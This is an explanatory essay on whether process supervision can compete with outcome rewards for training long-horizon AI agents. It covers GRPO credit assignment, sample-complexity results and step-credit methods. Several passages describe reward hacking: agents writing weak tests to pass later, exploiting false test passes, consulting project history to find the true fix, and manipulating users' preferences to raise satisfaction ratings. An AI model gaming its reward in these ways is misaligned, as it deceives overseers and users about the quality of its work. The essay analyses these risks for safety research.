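# Can process supervision compete with outcome rewards for training long-horizon AI agents?

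## What is being compared, and what would count as competitive?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since about 2024 developers have applied it to language-model agents, which work on a task over many steps by issuing a command, reading what comes back and issuing another. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, while process supervision rewards the individual steps the agent takes. The choice between them affects how capable the agent becomes, and some safety researchers think it also affects whether the agent learns to game its score.

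### A software repair in 40 steps

A small bug in DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry, will serve as the example. When a user removes one row from a dataset of ten, the library still reports ten. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) gives this bug as an example of the tasks it used. The agent starts with the bug report and a copy of the code, but isn't told where the fault is. It can search files, edit lines, run scripts and submit when it has finished. Suppose it takes 40 steps, the most that Golubev and colleagues allowed in their first stage of training.

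A step is one command, together with any reasoning the model writes before it. A rollout is one complete attempt, from bug report to submission, and the horizon, written H, is the number of steps in it, here 40. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each command it might issue next, given the commands and outputs so far. Training shifts those probabilities by changing the model's weights. The reward is a number assigned to what the agent did. Here, steps 1 to 39 earn 0, and step 40 earns 1 if the submitted change passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

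*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tests usually come in two groups. Some fail on the buggy code and should pass after the agent's repair, while others already pass and must keep passing, to make sure the repair breaks nothing else. If any test in either group fails, the reward is 0. Most of the solved tasks in the paper's data took between 20 and 60 turns, so a 40-step repair is not unusual.

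Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The result is checked by a program or against a reference answer, so no person or learned model has to grade it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, games, and factual questions whose answers can be looked up in a database as domains where such checks exist.

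To update the policy from a reward, the trainer needs something to compare that reward with. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Golubev and colleagues built on, runs the same task several times and scores each rollout against the group's average. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts at the DeepChem repair pass. The average is 0.3, and after division by the standard deviation each success scores about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty for long rollouts, which this example ignores. Every command in a rollout gets the same score, including those from the ten minutes the agent spent in the wrong file. Working out which steps caused the success or failure is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as rewards get sparser, meaning that there are more steps per reward.

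### Three things called process supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experimental comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, grade-school mathematics. It notes that a person who scores an intermediate step could be judging the step itself or deferring to its outcome. Later work has used the term "process supervision" for both. To tell the methods apart, we need to know where the reward for a step comes from and whether training passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

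*Outcome-derived step credit* computes the rewards for steps from final results. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), describes an influential early version called Math-Shepherd. It takes a partly finished solution, samples several continuations, and labels the latest step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. For the software repair, one would freeze the session after step 12, let the agent finish from there, say, eight times, and count how often the tests pass. The reward for step 12 is then an estimate of the final result, so it reflects what happens later in the session. The method offers faster learning, but there is no reason to expect extra safety. If the agent can pass by a trick that the tests miss, the step that makes the trick possible will earn high credit, and the method will credit that step more precisely than a reward based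 only on the final result would.

In *direct step judgement*, a person, a model, a rubric or a program scores each step without knowing how the rollout ended. A judge of the DeepChem repair might approve of a script that reproduces the bug before any edit, and mark down an edit to a file unrelated to datasets. Because people are slow, developers often replace them with a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They used it to pick the best of many finished solutions, but did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. Their result is therefore evidence about how well steps can be judged, and only indirect evidence about how well an agent learns from the judgements.

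A "process reward model" scores each step, but the term does not specify where the model's training labels came from. Zhang treats all such models as ways to divide the final reward among the steps. That description fits Math-Shepherd but not the model trained by Lightman and colleagues, whose human labellers read the steps. Human labels are not always fully separate from outcome information, though, because Uesato and colleagues' annotators could see the reference solution as they marked.

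The safety argument for direct judgement is that it doesn't reward an agent for tampering with users' preferences. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction, which may nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, a later change in their preferences brings no reward to the action that caused it. This argument holds only if each action is credited with its own rating alone, which direct judgement does not guarantee. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all the rewards from a step onwards, so step 12 gets credit for whatever the judge approves at step 30, and an agent can still learn to use step 12 to make later approval easier to get. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their process-supervised runs by treating every step as a separate episode, but many implementations do not.

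*Approval-only training* closes that gap. It updates each step only on its own immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The worked-out version is MONA, from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts step 12 to increase

r₁₂ + γr₁₃ + γ²r₁₄ + … + γ²⁸r₄₀,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. Approval-only training adjusts it to increase r₁₂ + a₁₂, where a₁₂ is the forecast. The overseer has to make the forecast without seeing what the action led to, which rules out the Math-Shepherd recipe.

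The claim for approval-only training is limited to multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer did not want. In the multi-step form, earlier steps set up a reward that the agent collects later, as when an agent writes weak tests at step 5 and passes them at step 30. Approval-only training removes the incentive for such a plan even if the overseer would not have recognised the plan as bad. It does not address a single step that fools the overseer when the agent takes it.

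In mathematics the three kinds can look more alike than they are. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, and found that its scores agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They attributed this partly to the subject, since a wrong step in arithmetic usually makes the final answer wrong. The safety argument is about cases where bad behaviour helps the score, as manipulation may help a satisfaction rating. In those cases, outcome-derived and direct signals should differ.

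### Sparse, delayed and missing outcomes

The case for rewarding steps also depends on what is wrong with the outcome signal. In the software repair example, feedback is *sparse but reliable*. The agent gets only one verdict after 40 steps, but it arrives within minutes and is mostly right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, point out that automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Developers work to reduce these errors. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and discarded tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. Song and colleagues disabled two commands that display a project's history, because an agent could have used them to look up the true fix.

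With *delayed* feedback, the verdict may be accurate but come too late to train on. Ought, a research organisation then working on AI tools for reviewing scientific literature, gave the long-term consequences of vaccines as an example in a 2022 post. Another example is a hiring decision that a firm can judge only by its returns years later. Golubev and colleagues needed more than 100 rounds of attempts and updates. If the verdicts for each round took a year to arrive, the same schedule would take over a century. Old records help somewhat, but they contain the decisions people made rather than those an agent would have proposed.

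For some tasks the outcome is *unavailable* because no practical measurement can settle whether the work was good. Ought's examples include AI policy and research on AI alignment. A government that adopts one policy cannot observe what would have happened under another. For other tasks, the outcome can be measured, but doing so is too expensive. Uesato and colleagues mention earlier work on summarising whole books, where paying people to judge each full summary would have been prohibitively expensive. The researchers instead had them judge summaries of short passages, which the system then combined into longer ones.

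Outcome-derived step credit can spread one test result over 40 steps, but it needs that result. When the outcome won't be known for years, or ever, the only process-supervision methods left are direct judgement and approval-only training. Outcome-based training can't use the true outcome either, so the competing method is more likely to be training on a measurable proxy, such as a user's rating on the day.

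### Ought's two arguments

In its post, Ought argued for process supervision on both capability and safety grounds. The argument starts from the observation that people often trust a result because of how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, even without a track record of similar telescopes, because they understood its parts and deployment plan.

The capability argument starts from the premise that outcome data are easy to collect for short tasks, such as keeping someone watching videos or persuading them in a brief conversation, and hard or impossible to collect for forecasting over decades, governance and much research. Training on outcomes will therefore make AI systems good at the short tasks first, but Ought would prefer a different order. If people can break a long task into short pieces that each make sense alone, they can demonstrate and grade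 the pieces, and a system can learn the long task without anyone having observed its outcome. In a literature review, for instance, the pieces might be clarifying the question, searching for candidate papers and checking each study for bias.

The argument depends on the "if", and Ought itself called this reduction the fundamental problem to solve. Uesato and colleagues, who are sympathetic, give an example of how demanding it can be. An optimiser can improve a computer chip's layout by measuring power consumption and area, without anyone understanding why one layout beats another. A process-based approach would need a judge with detailed expert knowledge of chip layout, because process supervision is only as good as the judge's understanding of the process. But chip layout has a measurable outcome, and Ought's argument is strongest for tasks that have none.

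On safety, Ought reasoned that nobody can fully specify a long-term objective, so outcome-based training must use proxies that don't fully distinguish being good from seeming good. As systems improve, more effort goes into raising the proxy, and eventually a system will compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easier way to raise it. If people build and check each part of a system for its own role, the system has no such overall measure to game. Ought called this "safety by construction", which is too strong a term for training in which a judge scores the steps, because the judge's approval is also a measure that an agent can learn to game.

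People might instead spend the same hours improving the outcome measures, by watching for gaming, penalising it and repairing the test. Uesato and colleagues argue that this works only for gaming that people can detect, and that some effects, such as an assistant's slow influence on what its users want, would be very hard to measure. That seems right for the cases they have in mind. Fixing the tests looks much more promising for software repair, where people can inspect the submitted code at leisure.

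Both of Ought's arguments need a step signal that does not depend on outcomes. Step credit derived from outcomes supports neither argument, because it requires outcome data and passes any flaw in the outcome measure on to the steps. Ought also conceded that training the whole system end to end can almost always do better on any single metric. It did not claim that process supervision wins when good outcome data exist, and it expected the two approaches to compete for adoption.

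### Four measures of competitiveness

The most familiar measure is *final task performance*, such as the share of repairs that an agent gets right. Golubev and colleagues raised their agent's score from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems. We can use such scores to compare training methods only if the models start from the same point. Song and colleagues reached 61.4% on the same problems, but their model had already reached 57.8% by imitating stronger models, and reinforcement learning added the other 3.6 points.

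Methods that reach the same performance can also differ in how much *compute and data* they need. In their first stage, Golubev and colleagues ran 10 rollouts on each of 300 problems per round, which required 3,000 test verdicts. With up to 40 steps per rollout, judging every step would require as many as 120,000 verdicts per round. That is too many for human judges, and a model judge would need additional compute. However, a method that extracts more from each rollout may need far fewer rollouts.

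*Wall-clock time* is not always proportional to compute. Golubev and colleagues alternated strictly between running attempts and updating the model, so each round lasted as long as its slowest rollout, even when many processors were idle. A judge who scores steps as they happen could in principle let learning start before the rollout ends, and where outcomes take years this advantage would far outweigh the others. But a careful judge can also slow training down. Farquhar and colleagues allow for forecasts that take an entire research project to produce.

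The remaining measure is *performance on what was wanted*, as opposed to performance on the reward used in training. The two differed mildly in an experiment by Uesato and colleagues. Their model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among the problems with correct answers, however, the outcome-trained model had made a reasoning mistake 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for the other, though these two figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The models therefore did about equally well if one wanted answers, but the imitation-trained model did better if one wanted explanations. In a coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders. Approval-only training earned less of the training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but its programs did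 better on tests that the agent had no part in writing.

Researchers call the performance lost by choosing a safer method its capability cost, or alignment tax. It is negative when the safer method also performs better, and whether it is positive or negative can depend on how performance is measured. Farquhar and colleagues concede that approval-only training will earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition, since only the latter tries to maximise total reward. Comparing the two on training reward would therefore decide the result in advance. The comparison has to use a measure that neither method trained on, and no such measure is readily available for tasks whose outcomes are unavailable. The nearest substitute is a task whose outcome the researchers know and keep out of the training.

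## How much can a long-horizon agent learn from one reward at the end?

In the software repair example, the agent takes 40 steps and receives one reward. How much it can learn from that reward, and how quickly that amount shrinks as tasks get longer, depends partly on the training algorithm. GRPO uses only some of the information in a set of rollouts. Theoretical results on what a learner could achieve by using all of it are much more favourable to outcome rewards, but they rely on assumptions that real agents only partly meet.

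### One score for 40 steps

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model for mathematics, introduced GRPO. An earlier method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out and compares the reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's average instead. In a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, rollout i gets the score, or *advantage*,

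A_i = (R_i − mean) / (std + δ),

where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

A success scores more when successes are rare. If one of eight attempts at the repair passes its tests, it scores +2.65 and each failure −0.38, compared with +1.5 and −0.65 when three of ten passed. The trainer then makes the commands in the successful rollout more likely and those in the other seven less likely. *PBSD* (2026), a paper on training search agents, writes this update out turn by turn. Leaving aside the limits that GRPO places on any single update, rollout i contributes an amount proportional to

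A_i × (∇log π(a₁) + ∇log π(a₂) + … + ∇log π(a₄₀)),

where π(a₁) is the probability that the model gave to its first command, and ∇ marks the change in weights that would raise it. A_i stands outside the bracket, so it multiplies all 40 terms equally. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same thing token by token, for the case where only the final output earns a reward and later rewards are not discounted. The limits on updates do make some tokens move further than others, but, as *Self-Credit* (2026) points out, those differences have nothing to do with what each turn contributed to the outcome.

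Uniform credit works on average. A helpful command appears more often in rollouts that beat their group's average, so its probability rises over many groups, while the effects on a pointless file search roughly cancel. But this averaging takes many rollouts. If each step of a 40-step repair goes right 90% of the time and one bad step makes the repair fail, a failed rollout contains about 36 good steps and 4 bad ones, and GRPO makes all 40 less likely.

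*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, reports that GRPO's comparison within groups is a partial exception, because it can assign some step-level credit as a side effect. This can happen, for example, when several rollouts open with the same commands and then diverge. The shared commands receive the combined scores of all those rollouts, while the commands after the split receive only their own rollout's score. Eight long attempts at a software repair probably won't share more than their first few commands, so the effect should be small for the steps that matter most here.

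### When every attempt fails

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, recommends tracking the share of such groups from the first step of a run, because learning can stop while the other measurements still look normal.

A simple model can estimate how common these groups should be. Suppose a rollout has H steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the rollout passes only if every step succeeds. The rollout then passes with probability p^H, and a group of eight contains no pass with probability (1 − p^H)⁸. With 40 steps and a 90% chance of success at each, a rollout passes with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and about 89% of groups contain no pass.

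| Each step succeeds | 40-step rollout passes | All eight rollouts fail | Average rollouts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 89% | 68 |
| 95% | 12.9% | 33% | 8 |
| 98% | 44.6% | 0.9% | 2 |

When step reliability rises from 90% to 98%, the agent goes from learning almost nothing to learning from nearly every group. But the improvement shrinks as tasks get longer, and at about 209 steps, an agent with 98% reliability learns as little as the agent in the first row of the table.

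The chance that a group contains a success rises slowly with group size. At 90% reliability, a group needs 47 rollouts before it is more likely than not to contain one, and a group of 64 still has none 39% of the time. Some methods, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews, replace unanimous groups with fresh ones or try to predict and skip them. Replacement keeps the updates informative but doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed for each success. In the first row of the table, the agent would run about nine groups of eight, or some 2,800 steps, for each group it could learn from.

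Real training runs have come close to these figures. In one experiment with sparse rewards in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every attempt failed in roughly 90% of groups at the start, and that share fell as the model improved. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with more problems on which every attempt failed performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that the missing signal hurts performance, because a worse model will fail every attempt on more problems regardless of what made it worse.

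*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's update is largest when the agent passes a task half the time. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are informative when the success rate is between 20% and 80%, a figure that matches groups of eight attempts. An average over many tasks can hide how few of them fall in that range. Suppose an agent passes one task in twenty 30% of the time and never passes the rest. Its average is again 1.5%, but now 95% of groups give no signal, while almost every group on the one task it can pass does. Developers therefore have good reason to pick tasks that the current model can sometimes do, since a task outside that range may contribute nothing, however useful it would be to learn.

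### How the signal fades with length

Groups with a single success do produce an update, but a noisy one. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average update, over all the rollouts the model might produce, with the random variation around it. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) consider a task with n intermediate points. The agent reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the earlier points required for it. With a reward only at the end, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2) as n grows. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) define the ratio in squared form and find that it is proportional to the number of rollouts times the success rate. The two results agree, because squaring p^(n/2) gives p^n, the success rate.

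The number of rollouts needed to keep the noise at a fixed level therefore grows as one over the success rate. If each step is 90% reliable, going from 40 to 80 steps raises the average number of rollouts per success from 68 to about 4,600. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the agent needed more than 12 million samples to get a single success. When they trained a language model on mathematics problems it almost never solved, outcome rewards alone produced no progress.

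Motwani and colleagues addressed the problem while keeping outcome rewards. They chained grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer became an input to the next problem, then trained a small model on chains that grew gradually from one problem to five. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. It solved 9.8% after the gradual schedule, but only 1.5% after training on five-problem chains from the start with the same amount of compute. In their mathematical model, the schedule makes the number of rollouts needed grow polynomially with chain length instead of exponentially, the same improvement that a reward at every step would give. This result depends on the model being trained keeping what it learned on shorter chains.

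The experiment supports outcome rewards, but its schedule uses more information than a single reward at the end of the full task. The final answer of a three-problem chain is also the third intermediate result of a longer chain, so the trainer can in effect check an answer at every stage. Many long tasks don't have checkable intermediate answers. For example, nobody has written tests for the first ten steps of the DeepChem repair, and it isn't clear what such tests would check.

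### What a better algorithm could recover

These difficulties are specific to algorithms that give a whole rollout one score and then average. A different algorithm might learn much more from the same rollouts and verdicts. Theorists study this through *sample complexity*, the number of rollouts a learner needs to get its policy within some error ε of the best available one. The analysis usually ignores how much computation the learner needs, and when it compares step rewards with final totals, it assumes both are correct.

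Step rewards turn out to be recoverable from totals, in much the way that one could work out the price of each grocery from a large pile of till receipts that list the items but print only the total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start with a fixed collection of rollouts, each labelled with its total reward. They use half of the collection to fit a reward for every combination of situation and command, choosing rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. They then fill in step rewards on the other half and pass it to any algorithm that expects them. The added error is at most proportional to

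H^(3/2) × √(C log|R| / n),

where n is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures coverage. The number of rollouts needed therefore grows roughly as H³ when C stays fixed. That is the sense in which outcome and process supervision are equivalent "up to polynomial factors".

The result assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the current situation and command, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also assumes that the data cover what a better policy would do. C is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and command, of how often such a policy would produce the pair to how often the pair appears in the recorded data.

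A toy task shows why this condition is milder than it sounds. At each of 40 steps the agent picks one of two commands, and the choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. If the recorded agent chose at random, the better command appears half the time at every step, so C is 2, but the best complete sequence appears only about once in a trillion rollouts. Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of individual situations and commands is enough to learn from totals. Earlier reasoning had suggested that this required coverage of complete sequences, and would therefore become exponentially harder with length. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms in use rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

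A polynomial factor can still be large at 40 steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) derives the factor for tasks where each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so that totals can reach H. With fixed coverage, a learner needs about H⁴/ε² rollouts with outcome labels, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For learning from step rewards, the paper cites an earlier lower bound of H³/ε². If that bound is achievable, outcome labels require H times as many rollouts, or 40 times as many in the running example. Preferences between pairs of complete rollouts give the same dependence on H as numerical totals.

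The powers of H depend on how each paper scales its rewards. Jia and colleagues limit the total reward for a rollout to between 0 and 1, and on that scale Ren and Xie's H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε². Rescaling doesn't change the factor of H between the two kinds of label.

A rough calculation on the two-command task shows why outcome labels can require more rollouts. To end within ε of the best total, the agent has to detect reward differences of about ε/H at each step. With step rewards, whose noise is at most about 1, that takes around H²/ε² rollouts. Ren and Xie require only that an outcome label be right on average, so it can be as noisy as a coin flip between 0 and H. Noise that large multiplies the number of rollouts by H², to around H⁴/ε². The gap in Ren and Xie's comparison is only a factor of H, but they compare the worst case for one kind of label with the worst case for the other, not both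 labels on the same task. A test suite that always returns the same verdict on the same code would be far less noisy than their theorem allows.

Step rewards reduce the number of rollouts but not the number of labels. Each rollout with step rewards needs H labels, so H³/ε² rollouts need H⁴/ε² labels, as many as the outcome learner uses. Step rewards therefore save money when rollouts are expensive and judgements are cheap. If a test run costs almost nothing and an expert needs several minutes to judge one step carefully, outcome labels can be cheaper overall even with 40 times as many rollouts.

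The results so far assume data fixed in advance, but agents in training generate their own. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that about C′H³/ε² rollouts, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the functions being learned, are then enough. Total reward is again between 0 and 1. C′, the task's *coverability*, is small if some mixture of data would cover every policy the agent might adopt, even if nobody has that data. The learner also needs a family of functions that can represent the true rewards and the estimates of future reward it forms as it learns.

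Chen and colleagues' algorithm is very different from GRPO. It repeatedly picks the most optimistic account of the task that still fits the data, then follows the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, for every value of h. It has to estimate step rewards and future rewards together, because if it fitted the rewards first and explored afterwards, it could get stuck where it collects no informative data and, in the worst case, never learn the task. The algorithm also requires an optimisation that they describe as computationally inefficient. They have a simpler version for tasks in which the same command in the same situation always has the same effect.

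### When totals hide the steps

The same paper contains a problem on which outcome labels do exponentially worse than step-by-step rewards. The problem has only two steps, and the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions. The reward is a simple curved function of a weighted sum of d features. With a reward at each step, known algorithms need about d²/ε² rollouts, but with only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number exponential in d. Outcomes can therefore be uninformative even over a short horizon when the reward depends on many features. This problem does not meet the conditions of Chen and colleagues' favourable theorem.

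Ren and Xie prove that the gap can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In their example, the reward is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, like a combination lock. If the lock has 40 dials with two positions each and the recorded attempts are random, every correct position appears in half the data, so coverage is as good as in the two-command task. But nearly every label is 0, and a 0 doesn't show which dials were wrong. Any learner therefore needs at least 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) attempts to come within 1/8 of the best policy. With a reward for each dial, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

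That result depends on the data being random. If the recorded attempts had each dial set correctly 90% of the time, the lock would open about once in 68 tries, and a single success would reveal the combination. Ren and Xie also describe an intermediate case, in which the step rewards are combined by something other than addition but changes in them still clearly affect the outcome. The number of rollouts needed in that case stays polynomial.

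Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that only a fraction η of the statistical evidence about whether a step was good or bad survives each later step. In a task of H steps, the final outcome then retains at most η^(H−t) of the evidence about step t. With one million outcomes and moderately strong initial evidence, a learner could evaluate steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Running more attempts in parallel gives limited help if their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts provides no more evidence than ten independent ones.

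Emadi says this setting falls outside the one Jia and colleagues studied because coverage here worsens exponentially with task length. The model also assumes that a rollout can be summarised as a sequence of states, each depending only on the one before, and that later steps always blur the effect of earlier ones to some degree. If every state led to its own distinct successor, η would be 1 and that effect would not fade.

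How much the result matters for capability depends on why the evidence fades. It may fade because later steps repair early mistakes. With η at 0.7 and Emadi's initial evidence, a learner would need roughly 11 million outcomes to judge the first of 40 steps, but the choice at that step changes the probability of success by at most about 0.02 percentage points. An agent that never learns to make that choice well would succeed almost as often, though the choice may still matter for other reasons, such as whether the step was honest. The evidence may instead fade because later steps usually fail anyway, as with the lock. In that case, a first step that hardly affects the current success rate could matter a great deal once the agent gets better at the later steps, so the missing evidence is an obstacle to learning.

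### Which assumptions fit real agents

Most of this argument depends on coverage, which is a stronger assumption for language-model agents than the toy task suggests. In the theorems, many rollouts can reach the same state by different routes. But an agent's literal state is the whole transcript so far, which two long rollouts almost never share. Covering every state would then mean covering every complete sequence, and the exponential ratio would return. Coverage remains a reasonable assumption if different transcripts can count as the same state, for instance because they leave the code in the same condition, or if the model that produces the data already behaves somewhat like the better policy.

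Pretraining often supplies good coverage. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, and the goal is to train it to reproduce those successes reliably. If the agent's own choices are the only source of randomness, the improved model will take each successful path exactly ten times as often as the current one, however long the path is. Coverage, measured by this ratio, is therefore no worse than 10. Golubev and colleagues' software agent started with a success rate of 11%, and Song and colleagues' started with 57.8%. At 11%, if all tasks were equally hard, about 31% of groups of ten attempts would contain no successes. Those groups would waste computing, but the others would provide plenty to learn from.

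These agents are in the easier regime for the tasks their developers chose. There is no such guarantee for tasks that require something the model almost never does, and benchmark averages don't show how many such tasks there are. Developers also tend to move to longer tasks as agents improve, which lowers the success rate again. Whether they can keep the new tasks within reach of the current model depends partly on whether good intermediate tasks exist, as they did for Motwani and colleagues' chains.

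Agents can often recover from mistakes, so not every step has to succeed. A software agent that edits the wrong line can run a script, see the error and undo the edit. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 10% of its steps but repairs nine in ten of them. Only 1% of steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, and if repairs take no extra steps, a 40-step rollout passes 67% of the time, compared with 1.5% without repairs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggests that the link between a correct step and final success is less direct in agent tasks than in mathematics. Some actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email, and tasks with many of them come closer to requiring every step to succeed.

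Steps can also depend on one another, making long tasks harder than the simple model predicts. Before training, Motwani and colleagues' model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved 20%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to skills that short problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. The model worked through each chain without outside feedback, whereas a software agent sees the result of every command, so agents may not show the same shortfall. Even so, multiplying an agent's success rates on short tasks is not a reliable way to estimate its success on long ones.

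The theorems also assume that step rewards are the true components of the total reward, and that process supervision reveals them. In the DeepChem repair, the tests define success for the finished code but don't show how much each of the 40 commands contributed, and a judge who scores the commands may be biased. The theorems therefore put an upper limit on how much step scores can help, but give no reason to expect that a mistaken judge's scores will help at all.

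The outcome label also has to be right on average, and small errors matter most where success is rare. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 1% of failed repairs. For an agent that succeeds 45% of the time, about one pass in 80 is false. For the agent with 90% step reliability, which succeeds 1.5% of the time, 40% of passes are false. GRPO gives every step of a false pass the same high score as a step of a real one, and that score is highest when passes are rare. A trick that passes the tests without a correct repair is therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks the agent can rarely solve.

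## Can credit for each step be worked out from the final outcome?

GRPO gives all 40 steps of a software repair the same score, even though a set of rollouts can contain much more information about the individual steps. Several recent methods try to recover that information. They start from the same final outcomes as GRPO, but score each step separately by comparing rollouts, predicting how a session will end, or having a model pick out the steps that mattered. These methods all use outcome-derived step credit, so they still reward a trick that fools the final check. Small agents in simple environments seem to learn better this way, but there is much less evidence for long tasks.

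### Comparing choices made in the same situation

Sometimes several rollouts reach the same situation and then do different things. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these moments to assign credit. Their method, GiGPO, runs each task eight times and then searches the records for repeated states, such as the same page of results in an online shop. For every step taken from a given state, it computes the discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by 0.95 for each further step the agent needed to reach it. The step's score is

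A^S = (its discounted return) − (average discounted return of all steps taken from that state),

optionally divided by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to GRPO's score for the whole rollout, with equal weight.

Suppose six rollouts each visit the same page once. Three choose link A, and two of them succeed. The other three choose link B and fail. Ignoring discounting, the average return from the page is 1/3. Subtracting this average from each rollout's return gives A a score of +2/3 in each successful rollout and −1/3 in the failed one, while B scores −1/3 every time. A averages +1/3 and B averages −1/3, so training shifts probability towards A.

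The choice of A in the failed rollout is still penalised, as it would be under GRPO. If these six rollouts are the whole group, the two methods give identical scores before any division by the standard deviation. The scores differ when the group also contains rollouts that never reached the page. If two more rollouts took a different route and succeeded, the group's success rate would be one half, so GRPO would score each success +1/2 and each failure −1/2. A would then average +1/6 and B −1/2. GRPO scores both choices lower because the page was a poor place to be, which was the result of an earlier step. GiGPO would still give averages of +1/3 and −1/3, because it compares only the rollouts that reached the page.

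The comparison also helps identify which step caused a rollout to fail. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 12, every rollout that passes through the resulting state fails. The average return from that state is 0, so the steps after the deletion get a step score of 0. The deletion scores below zero if other rollouts made a different choice at that point and succeeded. But GiGPO can't give a positive step score to a good step in a failed rollout, because the step's return is 0 and the average it is compared with is never below 0 (apart from small penalties for invalid commands).

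Discounting matters when an agent takes a detour. Feng and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it, while in another rollout it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. If the agent buys the right item immediately after opening it, the discounted returns are 0.86 for opening the wrong item, 0.95 for opening the right item and 0 for going to the next page, and the scores are +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The order is correct, but opening the wrong item still earns positive credit, and it scores lower than opening the right one only because it delays the purchase by two steps. The method therefore favors short routes. This is reasonable for shopping, but in software repair it would also count against an agent that spent five extra steps checking its fix.

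*Self-Credit* describes GiGPO as treating two steps as the same state when the environment returns the same text. A shopper who returns to a results page has learned that one item is wrong, but the method treats both visits as the same state because the page's text hasn't changed. This is a small problem in Feng and colleagues' experiments, where the agent sees only its last two observations and actions and picks from a list of permitted actions. It would be a larger problem in software repair, where the right next command depends on everything the agent has read so far.

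States recur often in simple environments. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, Feng and colleagues found that fewer than 35% of states appeared only once in a group of rollouts. Early in training, about 22% of states appeared ten times or more. Each group had only eight rollouts, so the agent was revisiting these states within a single rollout. By late in training, the share of states that appeared six to eight times had risen from 11% to 37.5%, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the agent had learned a routine and followed it in all eight attempts.

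### Estimating what a step is worth

The ideal score for choosing A would be +1/3 in all three rollouts, including the one that failed, because A leads to success two thirds of the time and the average success rate from that page is one third. To assign this score, the trainer needs to estimate Q(s, a), the expected final reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s), the expected final reward in state s before the agent chooses an action. The credit for the action is Q(s, a) − V(s).

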